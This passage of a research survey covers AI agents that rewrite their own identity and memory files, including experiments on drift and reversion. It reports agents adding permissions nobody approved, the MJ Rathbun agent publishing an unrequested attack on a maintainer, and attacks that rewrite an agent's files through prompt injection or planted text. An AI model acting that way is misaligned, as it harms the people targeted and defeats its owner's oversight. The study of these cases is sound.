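| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | −5,945 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | +25,307 |

The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from about 60,400 points to 20,400. The openness group scored significantly worse and the conservation group significantly better, but no other change was statistically significant. The average over all six groups fell by less than half a percent. Through editing, some agents dropped values that suited the task badly, but others lost values that had helped them.

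Liang and colleagues describe the edits only in general terms and quote none of them. In a preliminary reading, they found that most of the statements had become highly specific to the task and that many had grown to several times their original length. An agent that began with a general preference for bold changes would have ended with a long text about drawing shapes around fish. In MemGPT's terms, much of this sounds like ordinary memory that the agents had stored as values.

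At least three things could have brought the scores together. Claude Opus 5 may have edited every statement toward its trained preferences, as the anchor argument predicts. The agents may instead have learned similar lessons from the same task, and those lessons may have displaced the original values. Finally, a statement's length and wording may affect its score even when its meaning stays the same. Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a list of strict rules, keeping its meaning but adding about 40 words. Its average score fell by 12,268 points, which is most of the drop it showed when agents edited it themselves.

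The edited texts could help settle this. If the pull came from training, the sentence about bold transformations should have been toned down or removed. If task notes outweighed it, the sentence should still be there, along with a lot of advice about mackerel.

The result casts doubt on the view that agents grow by revising their values, because these agents had much better feedback than Sam. They could run a scoring program in every session, while Sam had only its user's silence. But the scores could still mislead, because each agent changed its code and its values in the same run. The code usually improved from session to session, so almost any edit to the values could seem to have worked. To find out whether an edit helped, an agent would have needed to run the same session several times with the edit and several times without it.

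Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to design an agent's values. Their results support the narrower claim that one carefully chosen statement did better when agents left it alone. A language model drafted the four Schwartz statements and the researchers then edited them, but over the six tasks only the openness statement clearly beat having no values. The researchers also had a research agent derive two value statements from AI papers. These were often cautious, and neither beat having no values in the two tasks where the researchers tried them.

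### Growth, drift and stability in short experiments

Growth has the least support of the three views, since neither Stroganov's audit nor the fishing task showed that repeated editing made agents better on average. But builders such as Kellogg and Hailey hope for a different kind of growth, in which an agent comes to suit one person over a long time. These experiments didn't test that, because none of the agents had an owner.

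Whether these edits show drift depends on what kind of change counts. GPT-4o reworded its text and Gemini returned to earlier personas, so both changed a lot but with little lasting direction. The permissions GPT-5.1 wrote are closer to what Tallam describes, because each was a small addition in the same direction and nobody approved them as a whole. The instruction to become happier acted like the steady bias in the toy model, and GPT-5.1 wrote no such permissions without it.

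The expectation that self-descriptions would stay stable held up best, at least for broad values such as honesty and for the differences between models. It held up less well for names, personas and work rules. An owner may therefore have good reason to expect an agent to keep calling itself honest, but much less reason to expect it to keep a particular sentence about when to ask permission.

All three experiments were short. Stroganov's runs mostly lasted 20 rounds or fewer, and an agent in the fishing task worked for at most seven and a half hours. None of the agents spent months doing real work for someone who relied on it, which is long enough that an agent's memory could fill with examples supporting a mistaken belief about the user.

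Studies of deployed agents don't necessarily fill this gap. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) placed thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook to compare the effects of different personalities, models and operating rules. The researchers gave no agent permission to change its own SOUL.md, to prevent personality drift that would have spoiled the comparison. The study therefore can't show what the agents would have written.

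Newer models might edit differently, as even two models from the same developer did. With no goal, GPT-4o stopped editing in one run out of three, and GPT-5.1 stopped in all three. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. The fishing task used the more recent Claude Opus 5, but the researchers' table of rival scores already includes GPT-6 Astra.

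## Whether the written description governs conduct

Hale, the trading agent, wrote increasingly elaborate accounts of its failings and never completed a trade. Researchers have tested how far a written description governs an agent's behavior by rewriting the description, restoring the old one, and giving the same description to a different model.

### Rewriting the description

Tallam ran the most direct test of a rewrite. The original description described the agent as "careful, thorough, and uncertainty-aware" and told it to prefer clarifying questions when the stakes were meaningful. The edited version called it "concise, decisive, and action-oriented" and told it to use as few caveats as possible, which is close to the change Sam made to its own file. GPT-4.1 mini advised on five awkward office problems under each description. In one, a payment request looked odd but fell below the amount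 that triggers a manual check. In another, an engineer wanted to release a fix after only a quick test.

A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7. The average score for how strongly an answer showed the edited character rose from 2.0 under the original description to 7.0 under the edited one. Readiness to act rose from 3.0 to 6.0, and attention to uncertainty fell from 7.0 to 4.0. The agent had no memories yet, so a few sentences in the description were enough to turn cautious advice into brisk advice.

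Those sentences mostly described a way of answering, though, so the model only had to write that way, not take actions such as releasing a payment or installing a patch. The judge also read the active description before scoring, so it could look for that character.

Tallam's second experiment, a pilot with ten tasks, measured the text directly instead of using a judge. A two-sentence change of the same kind shortened GPT-4o mini's answers by 68%, from an average of 1,580 characters to 508. The same edit shortened Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by only 11%, from 1,726 characters to 1,530, although the wording of both models' answers changed a great deal.

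The thirteen OpenClaw agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* show the effect of a description outside the laboratory. Four of them ran on the same model and differed only in SOUL.md. "Oracle", whose file called for speaking rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment on Moltbook, and "Explainer" averaged 261. "Contrarian" used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as an agent with the default file. Four other agents kept the default SOUL.md but had different operating rules and memory settings, and each averaged between 66 and 93 words.

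Part of that spread may come from the wake-up message, which told the SOUL.md agents at every session to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". Most agents get no such reminder. Each file also had only one agent, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Choices that a persona barely moves

A description most easily changes the length and tone of a model's responses. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested choices instead, with twelve models and tasks adapted from psychology. To measure sycophancy, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, then repeated the dilemma, preceded by a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Prompting for an agreeable persona strongly raised the models' ratings of their own agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95) but had no statistically significant effect on whether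 they changed their answers (0.03).

An agreeable character can keep its moral views, so the models may have interpreted the persona sensibly. But the result shows that self-reports can mislead, because a researcher who had only asked the models about themselves would have thought the persona worked very well.

Records of agents at work support the same conclusion. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) compared traits derived from what agents did in their tasks with the traits the models reported on questionnaires. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value. Even extraversion and "energetic", which should be related, correlated at only 0.07. An agent doesn't reread its questionnaire answers before acting, as it does an identity file, but its conduct may not match either description.

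*Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran Claude Code agents on an island in a virtual world for 30 hours, five of them without SOUL.md and with a reduced system prompt. It found no clear difference in the range of activities those five took up. Range is a coarse measure and five agents is a small sample, but the result suggests that much of what an agent does with its time can come from the model and the surroundings.

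A description seems to influence conduct more when it names that conduct. In the fishing task, coding agents whose values called for bold changes wrote different programs from those told to take the smallest step. "I act quickly because my user dislikes questions" names a way of acting, so it probably has more influence than a line calling Sam easygoing.

### Putting the old description back

If the description alone determined conduct, restoring the original description would restore the original conduct. Tallam tested this in the first experiment with two further conditions. In one, the agent had the edited description and a memory built up while a user repeatedly asked for speed. In the other, Tallam restored the original description but kept that memory.

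| Condition | Description | Memory | Edited character | Readiness to act | Thoroughness | Attention to uncertainty | Fit with active description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Yes | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

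The *residue* is the part of the change that remains after the old description has returned. Tallam calculates it from the scores for the edited character:

$$\text{residue} = \frac{\text{reverted} - \text{control}}{\text{edit and memory} - \text{control}} = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

A residue of 0 would mean that restoring the text returned the agent to its original behavior, and a residue of 1 would mean that restoring it had no effect. The residue was 0.65 for readiness to act, so about two-thirds of that change survived, and 0.94 for both thoroughness and attention to uncertainty.

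The last column of the table shows that after the reverted agent read that it was careful and thorough, it gave answers that the judge rated a poor match for that description. An owner could not have detected this mismatch by reading the file.

The experiment doesn't show that the edit caused the residue. In the memory phase, the user had said things like "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response" and had asked the agent to remember them. An agent that stores such a request and then gives brisk advice is doing what its user wants, and it might have done the same if nobody had edited its description.

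To separate the effect of the edit from that of the user's requests, Tallam would have needed a control agent that received the same requests but kept the original description throughout. If that agent also scored 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect, and the user's requests would account for the whole 0.68. If it scored 3, most of the residue would come from the edit, perhaps because an agent described as decisive stores more of what the user says about speed. Even with this control, five tasks and one small model would have been too few to establish the size of the effect.

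Restoring a description can also take effect immediately. Fraile Navarro supplied Paul's persona at the start of a conversation, dropped it for a turn and then supplied it again. In all five such conversations, the agent went from treating Paul as a third party to speaking as Paul. But the persona had been missing for only one turn, and the agent had not spent weeks collecting notes as somebody else. The return of Paul's name is therefore little evidence about whether restoring a file would also change habits supported by a memory full of examples.

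### Fifty notes about software

In a pilot, Tallam tried to confirm the residue on two model families without using a judge. The pilot tested every combination of the same four conditions, two models, three random seeds and ten tasks, for a total of 240 answers. The tasks again called for judgment, such as how soon to disclose a breach or whether to cut off someone's access. Tallam measured each answer's *embedding distance* from the control answer to the same task. This distance is one minus the cosine similarity, the measure that Smallville's software used to compare memories.

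| | Control | Edit only | Edit and memory | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, distance from control | 0 | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4o mini, characters | 1,580 | 508 | 318 | 575 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, distance from control | 0 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, characters | 1,726 | 1,530 | 818 | 1,143 |

The control's distance from itself is zero, so the residue is the reverted distance divided by the distance with edit and memory. Tallam calculated this ratio for each task and seed, then averaged the results, getting 0.784 for GPT-4o mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals were 0.719 and 0.744, far above Tallam's preset success threshold of 0.30. Counting changed characters instead gave even higher ratios, but that method mostly measures how much shorter the answers had become.

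Tallam concedes that these ratios can't show why the answers differed. No condition both restored the text and cleared the memory. The agent also hadn't written the memories itself. Tallam gave every agent that had a memory the same 50 short questions and answers on technical matters such as software versions.

This second fact weakens the pilot more than Tallam acknowledges. The edit could have left a trace only in the memory, but the memory was the same list of 50 unrelated notes whatever the description said. The reverted agent therefore read the original description and the same notes it would have read without the edit, so the pilot could not have detected any residue.

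The notes alone moved Claude Haiku's answers slightly further from the control than the edit alone did (0.145 against 0.130), and on GPT-4o mini the two effects were about equal. The notes were only a list of trivia about software, yet they apparently changed the agents' advice as much as a new character did. They were also brief, and the agents' answers became brief when the notes were in context. GPT-4o mini's reverted answers were just over a third as long as its control answers.

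Even that comparison lacks a baseline. Two answers to the same prompt usually differ somewhat, but comparing the control with itself hides this. On GPT-4o mini, an ordinary difference of about 0.06 would produce a ratio of 0.30 even if the old description had worked perfectly. Tallam could estimate this difference by comparing control answers from different seeds.

Tallam has planned a larger study of 2,700 answers, with three models, three kinds of task and six conditions. No results seem to have been published by early December 2026. One of the new conditions restores the text and clears the memory, but as Tallam points out, this gives the model the same input as the control. Another condition, which should be more useful, replaces the memories with meaningless filler of equal length. If the filler changes the answers as much as the memories do, the cause is the amount of text in the context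 window rather than its content.

### Exchanging memories between agents

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, come closer to separating the two influences. Their agents, all running on one Qwen model, talked to one another on three simulated social platforms. Each had a fixed persona and wrote its own memories. The researchers added one character with a strongly authoritarian persona to a world of 50 ordinary characters. They saved copies of the agents at intervals, swapped either the personas or the memories, and tested the copies on a battery of 40 personality tasks.

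They scored each copy by its distance from the ordinary agents' average, on a scale where 1 is the most extreme result of the authoritarian agent. Over twenty pairs of agents, the averages were:

| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Swapping either the persona or the memory moved an agent more than halfway to the other character, and swapping the memory moved it slightly further. The second row resembles a restored description, because the agent reads an ordinary persona but its memories were formed under an authoritarian one. Tallam's formula gives a residue of (0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187), or 0.59. This comparison includes the right control, an ordinary agent with its own memory, which Tallam's pilot lacked.

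One complication is that the authoritarian agent met different people and had different conversations from the other agents, so its memories differ in their events as well as in the outlook of the character that wrote them. All twenty pairs included this one agent, whose persona was much further from the others than quick Sam is from careful Sam.

Alisch and colleagues also put some agents with exchanged memories back into a running world. By then the authoritarian agent had stopped taking part. An ordinary agent that received its memory and conversation history took no action for 24 hours, while an unaltered copy of the ordinary agent took 49 actions. A second exchange, between two active agents named Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more convincing because inactivity is easy to continue. The agent with Jacquelynn's persona and Leonard's history sent 1,148 messages to others, while its unaltered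 copy sent 53. Leonard's regular partner, Mary, stopped writing to Leonard's account and began writing to the one that now had Leonard's memories.

Swapping the personas of the same two agents changed how active they were about as much as swapping their histories did. But whether they used private messages or public posts depended almost entirely on their histories. These live tests covered only six cases. The agents also received each other's whole conversation history along with the memories, so the tests don't show what a memory file would do alone.

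Some designers rely on memory to preserve an agent's character if its description is lost. In *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, Menon (2026) stores the agent's memories and its SOUL.md in separate files so that an agent that lost its SOUL.md could be rebuilt from its memories, though Menon hasn't tested this by removing either file. The results of Alisch and colleagues make the idea plausible. They also mean that an owner who wants to remove a character can't rely on replacing its SOUL.md.

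### The same description on another model

Letta's developers expect an agent's learned text to persist as the models running it are replaced. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona and memory to see whether the agent would behave the same on each. The persona was an office assistant that treated rules as non-negotiable. The memory recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut a corner, including one when a colleague said that everybody else skipped the step.

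Each test had three turns. The researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a multiple-choice case from one of twelve regulated fields, sometimes involving an impatient manager or a deadline. Finally, they pushed back against its choice. A fourth model judged how firmly the agent had committed itself at the start and whether its last choice followed the rules. The researchers ran 96 cases five times on each of the three models under four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. The agent had the stored text, the same text again in a fresh session, no stored text, or a version that added a reminder of its identity.

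| Model | Followed the rules without the stored text | With the stored text | Effect of the text, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 |

Only the effect on Gemma was statistically significant. Gemma followed the rules least often of the three models without the persona and memory, and most often with them. In the toy model of drift, this would mean a sizable weight on the file for Gemma and a weight near zero for the other two. The effect on Gemma was largest, at 10 points, when someone argued that the rule didn't apply. One of the stored memories describes a similar argument, but this breakdown is exploratory.

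With the stored text in place, moving the agent between GLM and Gemma changed its rate of compliance by 3.3 points, and moving it between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. Repeating the test on the same model changed it by less than 1. Between GLM and DeepSeek the difference was 0.7 points, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the agent's identity survived this move. Their conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 3.5 points and a difference as large as the other two remains possible. Two models can also break the rules equally often but in different cases, and a user whose case moved from one model to the other would notice.

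The study probably understates how much a self-description can affect conduct. Even the agents without a persona had the rules of their field in the system prompt, so the persona largely repeated an instruction the model already had. There was also little room for improvement above 94%. No other instruction backed up Sam's line about asking before deleting, so removing it could matter far more.

The agents' statements about themselves did not help predict which ones would break the rules. The judge rated the opening commitment as strong or absolute in every run, on every model, with or without the persona. Yet between 3% and 6% of the agents with the standard persona and memory then broke the rules. An owner who changed models and asked the agent whether it still put policy first would have heard yes each time. Kang and colleagues also told the agent that its model had changed and that it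 should return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift, but this made no detectable difference.

None of the three models had written the memory, whereas a real agent's notes are written by the model it is leaving. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, advise owners to treat an upgrade as a memory migration and to test the new model on the old notes first. According to Kang and colleagues' summary of that work, records in a fixed format moved between models reliably, but accuracy with condensed notes in ordinary language changed by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the direction of the move. Identity files are also usually written in ordinary language.

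The Moltbook experiment gives a rough idea of how an agent's manner changes with the model. Five agents had the default SOUL.md, and each ran on a different model. Their average length per post or comment ranged from 92 to 216 words. The agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed in a single forum all week, while the one on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in eight.

### Parts in storage and parts at work

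An agent can have every part of its identity stored and still act without some of them. Perrier and Bennett divide an identity into parts, such as a name, a role and a rule, and call a part *active* at a given step if the text or setting it depends on can affect the model's next output. For example, a rule in a file that the agent hasn't opened is stored but inactive.

They then distinguish two conditions over a stretch of several steps. The parts *occur* if each is active at some step in the stretch, and they are *co-instantiated* if all of them are active at the same step. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because the parts may be active at different steps.

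Suppose Sam should combine two things when it deletes a file: the rule about asking first, and a list of clients whose files exist in only one copy. Its software loads notes as they seem relevant and drops them again. On three days, Sam takes three steps and deletes a file at the third:

| Day | Active at step 1 | Active at step 2 | Active at step 3 (deletion) | Parts occur | Parts co-instantiated |
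|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rule | List | Neither | Yes | No |
| Tuesday | Rule | Both | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Wednesday | Rule | Both | Neither | Yes | Yes |

Perrier and Bennett define a *weak persistence* score, the share of stretches in which the parts all occur, and a *strong persistence* score, the share in which they occur at the same time. Sam's scores are 1 and 2/3. A quiz that asked about the rule and the list separately would detect both every day. Even the strong score is too high, because on Wednesday both parts were active together but were gone before the deletion. An overseer has to look at the step where the agent acted to learn what could have governed the action, and Sam had both parts active at that step only on Tuesday.

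Paul's fault was a real case of this. Fraile Navarro calls an identity *represented* if the model has information about it, and *enacted* if the model speaks from it. Without the persona text, Paul was still represented but no longer enacted.

Software that loads all of SOUL.md before every call avoids the problem for anything in that file, because all its sentences are active together at every step. Tallam still applies the distinction to the reverted agent, arguing that the parts of its identity were back but no longer worked together. However, the restored description was in the prompt each time the agent answered, so the parts were active together by Perrier and Bennett's definition, but the agent gave more weight to its memories.

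A description can govern an action only if the two are in the window together, but that isn't enough. An overseer can use the definition to establish that a rule had no chance of influencing a deletion. If the rule did have a chance, the overseer can learn whether it made any difference only by comparing what happens with and without it. Perrier and Bennett derive their scores mathematically and leave measuring them on real agents to others.

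### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers, rather than agents, chose the edits tested in all of these experiments. They used descriptions that were nearly opposites, which makes an effect easy to find. Agents that edit their own descriptions often make much smaller changes or only reword the text, and those edits may affect conduct less than Tallam's edit did.

A decisive experiment would begin with two identical copies of an agent like Sam and give them the same work for several weeks. One copy could edit its description and the other couldn't. Call the original description $D_0$ and the edited one $D_1$, and call the memories that the two copies built up $M_0$ and $M_1$. The researchers would then combine the pieces in fresh copies:

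| | No memory | Memory of the copy that couldn't edit | Memory of the copy that could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | $D_0$ alone | $D_0$ with $M_0$ | $D_0$ with $M_1$ |
| Edited description | $D_1$ alone | $D_1$ with $M_0$ | $D_1$ with $M_1$ |

The first column shows what the text does alone. Residue would compare agents that all have a memory, so that merely having one doesn't count as a trace of the edit. With $c$ for the measured conduct:

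$$\text{residue} = \frac{c(D_0, M_1) - c(D_0, M_0)}{c(D_1, M_1) - c(D_0, M_0)}$$

Suppose Sam asks before 90% of deletions with $D_0$ and $M_0$, 20% with $D_1$ and $M_1$, and 50% with the original description, $D_0$, and the memory from its quick period, $M_1$. The residue is then (50 − 90) / (20 − 90), or 0.57. If training fixed Sam's behavior, all six versions would ask at about the same rate. If the description governed conduct, the rate would differ between the two rows but not across the columns. A ratchet would produce a low rate for $D_0$ with $M_1$.

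A test of conduct would have to measure more than an agent's advice or its answers about itself. The fresh copies could work with real tools on disposable files while a program counted how many files they deleted and how many questions they asked. The tasks should also come from outside the original setting. If Sam spent its weeks on invoices, a test on invoices might only show that it remembered how this user likes them handled, while a test on somebody else's photographs would show whether it had become quick in general. Every combination would need many repetitions to measure how much an unchanged agent varies. It would also need more than one model, since Gemma and GLM responded very differently to the same text.

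The hardest part would be giving both copies the same experience. Once one copy of Sam starts cancelling subscriptions without asking, its experiences will differ from those of the copy that asks. The researchers could script the user's replies so that both copies see the same events, but this would remove one of the main ways an edit might have lasting effects. Letting their experiences diverge would preserve those effects but make it harder to tell which of them came from the text. The researchers would probably have to run the experiment both ways.

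## Who made the change: the agent, its owner or an outsider

A researcher can compare two copies of Sam, but outside the laboratory there is usually only one copy of an agent and often no record of how its self-description was written. The best-known example is MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that publicly attacked a programmer in February 2026. Its SOUL.md could plausibly be the work of its owner, of the agent itself, or of somebody it came across online.

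### A rejected contribution

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. On February 10, the agent MJ Rathbun sent the project a *pull request*, a proposed change to its code. According to Longterm Wiki, the change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files, and the agent measured a 36% speedup. Shambaugh closed the request because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the project had reserved the task for people.

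In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to take part in every new contribution, to reduce the load on its volunteers. He had also written up this task for beginners, spending longer on the description and measurements than the change itself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

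The agent researched Shambaugh, wrote a post of about 1,100 words and linked to it in the discussion of its pull request. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and made claims that he disputes. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link straight to its blog.

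### What the operator said

The agent's owner, usually called the operator, came forward anonymously about a week later. Their post, quoted by bb88 in *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, begins "First, I'm a human typing this post". The operator describes a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything it did.

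The operator said they hardly supervised the agent. It set its own reminders to check GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. When it did report a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". Sam's user said much the same about the invoices, though less bluntly.

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The operator says that when the agent reported the angry reactions, they told it only that "you should act more professional". They left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

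The operator also published the SOUL.md. They couldn't say when two of its rules, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or which model added them. They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that "some configuration drift" had happened there.

### The file beside OpenClaw's default

MJ Rathbun's file follows the older, longer wording of OpenClaw's template, which survives in a copy titled *SOUL.md*. These are the differences that matter most:

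| | Default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | The agent is allowed to disagree and have preferences | The agent should have strong opinions and stop hedging |
| Opposition | No rule | "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." |
| Free speech | No rule | "Always support the USA 1st ammendment and right of free speech." |
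| Public actions | "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)." | No rule |
| Editing the file | The agent may update it and should tell the user | The same |

The missing rule may matter as much as the new ones. If the operator's account is true, the attack was a public action nobody had requested, and the default template's warning would have applied to it. By May 2026 the template was more specific, and OpenClaw now tells agents to check before "public or outbound actions nobody asked for".

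Shambaugh finds it remarkable how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak (text crafted to defeat a model's safety training), only plain statements of who the agent is and what it believes. He thinks those statements explain the attack. But the file also includes "Don't be an asshole" and "charm over cruelty", so the agent had some instructions that could encourage an attack and others that discouraged one. Nobody seems to have tested how the same models respond to the same rejection with the default file, which would show how much the wording contributed.

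Much of the remaining text probably originated in OpenClaw's Molty prompt or a similar one, rather than with the operator or the agent. The Molty prompt calls for strong opinions, one-sentence answers, natural wit, swearing and calling out bad ideas, all of which appear in the text. If the operator pasted in such a prompt, a model would have written most of these lines in one go, on its owner's orders. This could also explain why the warning about public actions is missing, because the Molty prompt instructs the agent to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook.

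It is a guess that MJ Rathbun's file borrowed from the prompt, since the OpenClaw guide that contains the prompt may be newer than the file. In the same guide, OpenClaw warns owners whose agents reply in public to make sure "the tone still fits the room", and gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule.

### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, describes three ways it could have come about and gives his personal estimate of the odds of each.

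| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | 75% | Activity day and night; long posts in quick succession, in a model's style and with factual errors; an apology and no further attacks; the operator's denial |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous operator whom nobody can check, who waited six days and could have sent the agent messages throughout |
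| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity |

Shambaugh takes the agent's activity on GitHub as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously when it published the attack. It worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in.

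The timing is good evidence against a human impostor, who would have needed to sleep. It is much weaker evidence against an order from the operator, because a five-word message could have set off the attack without changing its timing, style or factual errors. To judge whether the agent acted on its own or on the operator's order, we mostly have to rely on the operator's word and on guesses about motive.

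The motives are unclear too. The agent's apology doesn't look like the work of someone who wanted a fight, and nobody had much reason to expect the story to spread. Somebody did launch a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, but Shambaugh suspects they were unrelated opportunists.

### Written by the owner or edited by the agent

Shambaugh splits the autonomous explanation in two. In one version, the operator wrote a combative file and then neglected the agent. In the other, the agent's own edits made the file combative, through a random walk that depended on where the file started and what the agent read. He doesn't divide the 75% between them. He thinks the truth lies between the two, with the operator writing several lines, the agent making some edits, and the operator loosely monitoring the result.

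In support of the first version, he points to errors such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment", which look like a person's mistakes because language models rarely make them. The operator also had a reason to play down their own part. In support of the second, he notes that the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, that many of its lines read like a model's prose, and that the operator didn't know when two of the rules had appeared.

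Those two rules are a poor example of drift, though, because both show signs that a person typed them. The one about free speech contains the misspelling "ammendment". The sign in the other, "Don't stand down", is weaker. It is the only rule with curly apostrophes in the copy of the SOUL.md that Shambaugh published, so somebody may well have typed it elsewhere and pasted it in. Shambaugh doesn't apply this test to the SOUL.md, but he noticed that the operator's post uses curly apostrophes and the agent's posts use straight ones, and concluded that the operator had written that post in a word processor.

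That person may not have been the operator. Some models also produce curly apostrophes, and this agent ran on several models. The agent could also have copied the sentence from a person's Moltbook post. Still, little in the text supports the operator's suggestion that these two rules drifted in without human help.

The other clues are weaker. The file told the agent to inform the user of any change, but an operator's not hearing of one would be weak evidence here, because this operator had told the agent not to ask and read its blog instead of its messages. The eleven days between the creation of the agent's GitHub account and the attack don't rule out self-editing either, because the agents on the *Memory Dashboard* edited their files many times a day, and a single edit is enough to add a rule.

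The agent's own statements don't establish who made the change. In a later post it wrote about its SOUL.md, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." In a GitHub comment, it discussed the guidance its operator had given it after the incident, but it named the operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", and crabby-rathbun is the agent's own account. Shambaugh puts little weight on that comment. An agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can tell who wrote its file only if another file records it.

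### The record that would have settled it

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh appealed to whoever ran the agent: "we need to see the history of its SOUL.md document". Dated versions of the file would show when "Don't stand down" appeared and whether the warning about public actions disappeared at the same time. They wouldn't be enough by themselves, because an owner's request and an agent's own decision can produce the same change to the file. Each question needs its own record:

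| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| When did a line enter or leave the file? | Dated versions of SOUL.md |
| Did the agent save the change? | The log of its tool calls |
| What led the agent to make the change? | The text in its context window just before, such as a message from the operator or a Moltbook post |
| Did the operator order the attack? | Every message to the agent before and during the 59 hours |
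| Did the file make a difference? | The name of the model and its full prompt, so that others could rerun the case with the default file |

The operator's virtual machine would have held most of this, if they kept it, but an anonymous person could also forge all of it. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts, but that proves only who controls the account now. Any prompts stored by the companies whose models the agent used would have been a better check, since they would include SOUL.md as it was at the time. But the operator spread the work over several companies, which ensured that no single one could supply the whole history.

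Shambaugh argues that who made the change matters less than people think, because personalized harassment now takes little effort whether or not a person orders it. That is reasonable from the target's point of view, but the answer matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. If the operator wrote the file, blocking the agent from editing it would have changed nothing, but if the agent picked up the rules on Moltbook, a block might have kept them out.

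### When an outsider writes the file

OpenClaw and Moltbook were both very new when the operator connected them. On January 30, a day before MJ Rathbun's GitHub account appeared, Willison (2026) wrote in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that OpenClaw was two months old. He also thought OpenClaw was the software of its kind most likely to lead to disaster, because of *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads a text for information and follows instructions hidden in it.

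According to Platformer, such an agent is easy to exploit because it can reach private data, reads material from strangers, and can send messages out. The security company Palo Alto Networks adds a fourth factor, persistent memory. Memory matters most for an agent's identity, because if the agent copies a stranger's instruction into SOUL.md, the instruction remains after the chat ends.

Some outsiders are open about what they are doing. The website of a religion for Moltbook's agents invited them to become prophets by running a script that rewrote their SOUL.md, and one of the religion's tenets was "The Soul is Mutable". Other outsiders change a file without meaning to, as the readers whose upvotes shaped Hazel_OC's instructions probably did. Others plant text to make the agent act against its owner.

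*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much damage planted text can do. It divides everything an OpenClaw agent stores into three kinds. *Capability* is what the agent can do, stored in its skills folder. *Identity* is who it is and how it behaves, which covers SOUL.md, the operating rules and the owner's profile. *Knowledge* is what it has learned, stored in its long-term memory file.

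The researchers ran OpenClaw on four models, with email, payments and files connected through accounts they controlled, and counted how often the agent took a harmful action without asking first. Tampering with the identity files raised the average rate across the models from about a quarter of cases to nearly two-thirds. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted best, but its rate still tripled. Tampering with the memory file did slightly more harm than tampering with identity, which fits Tallam's view that memory is harder to govern than the self-description.

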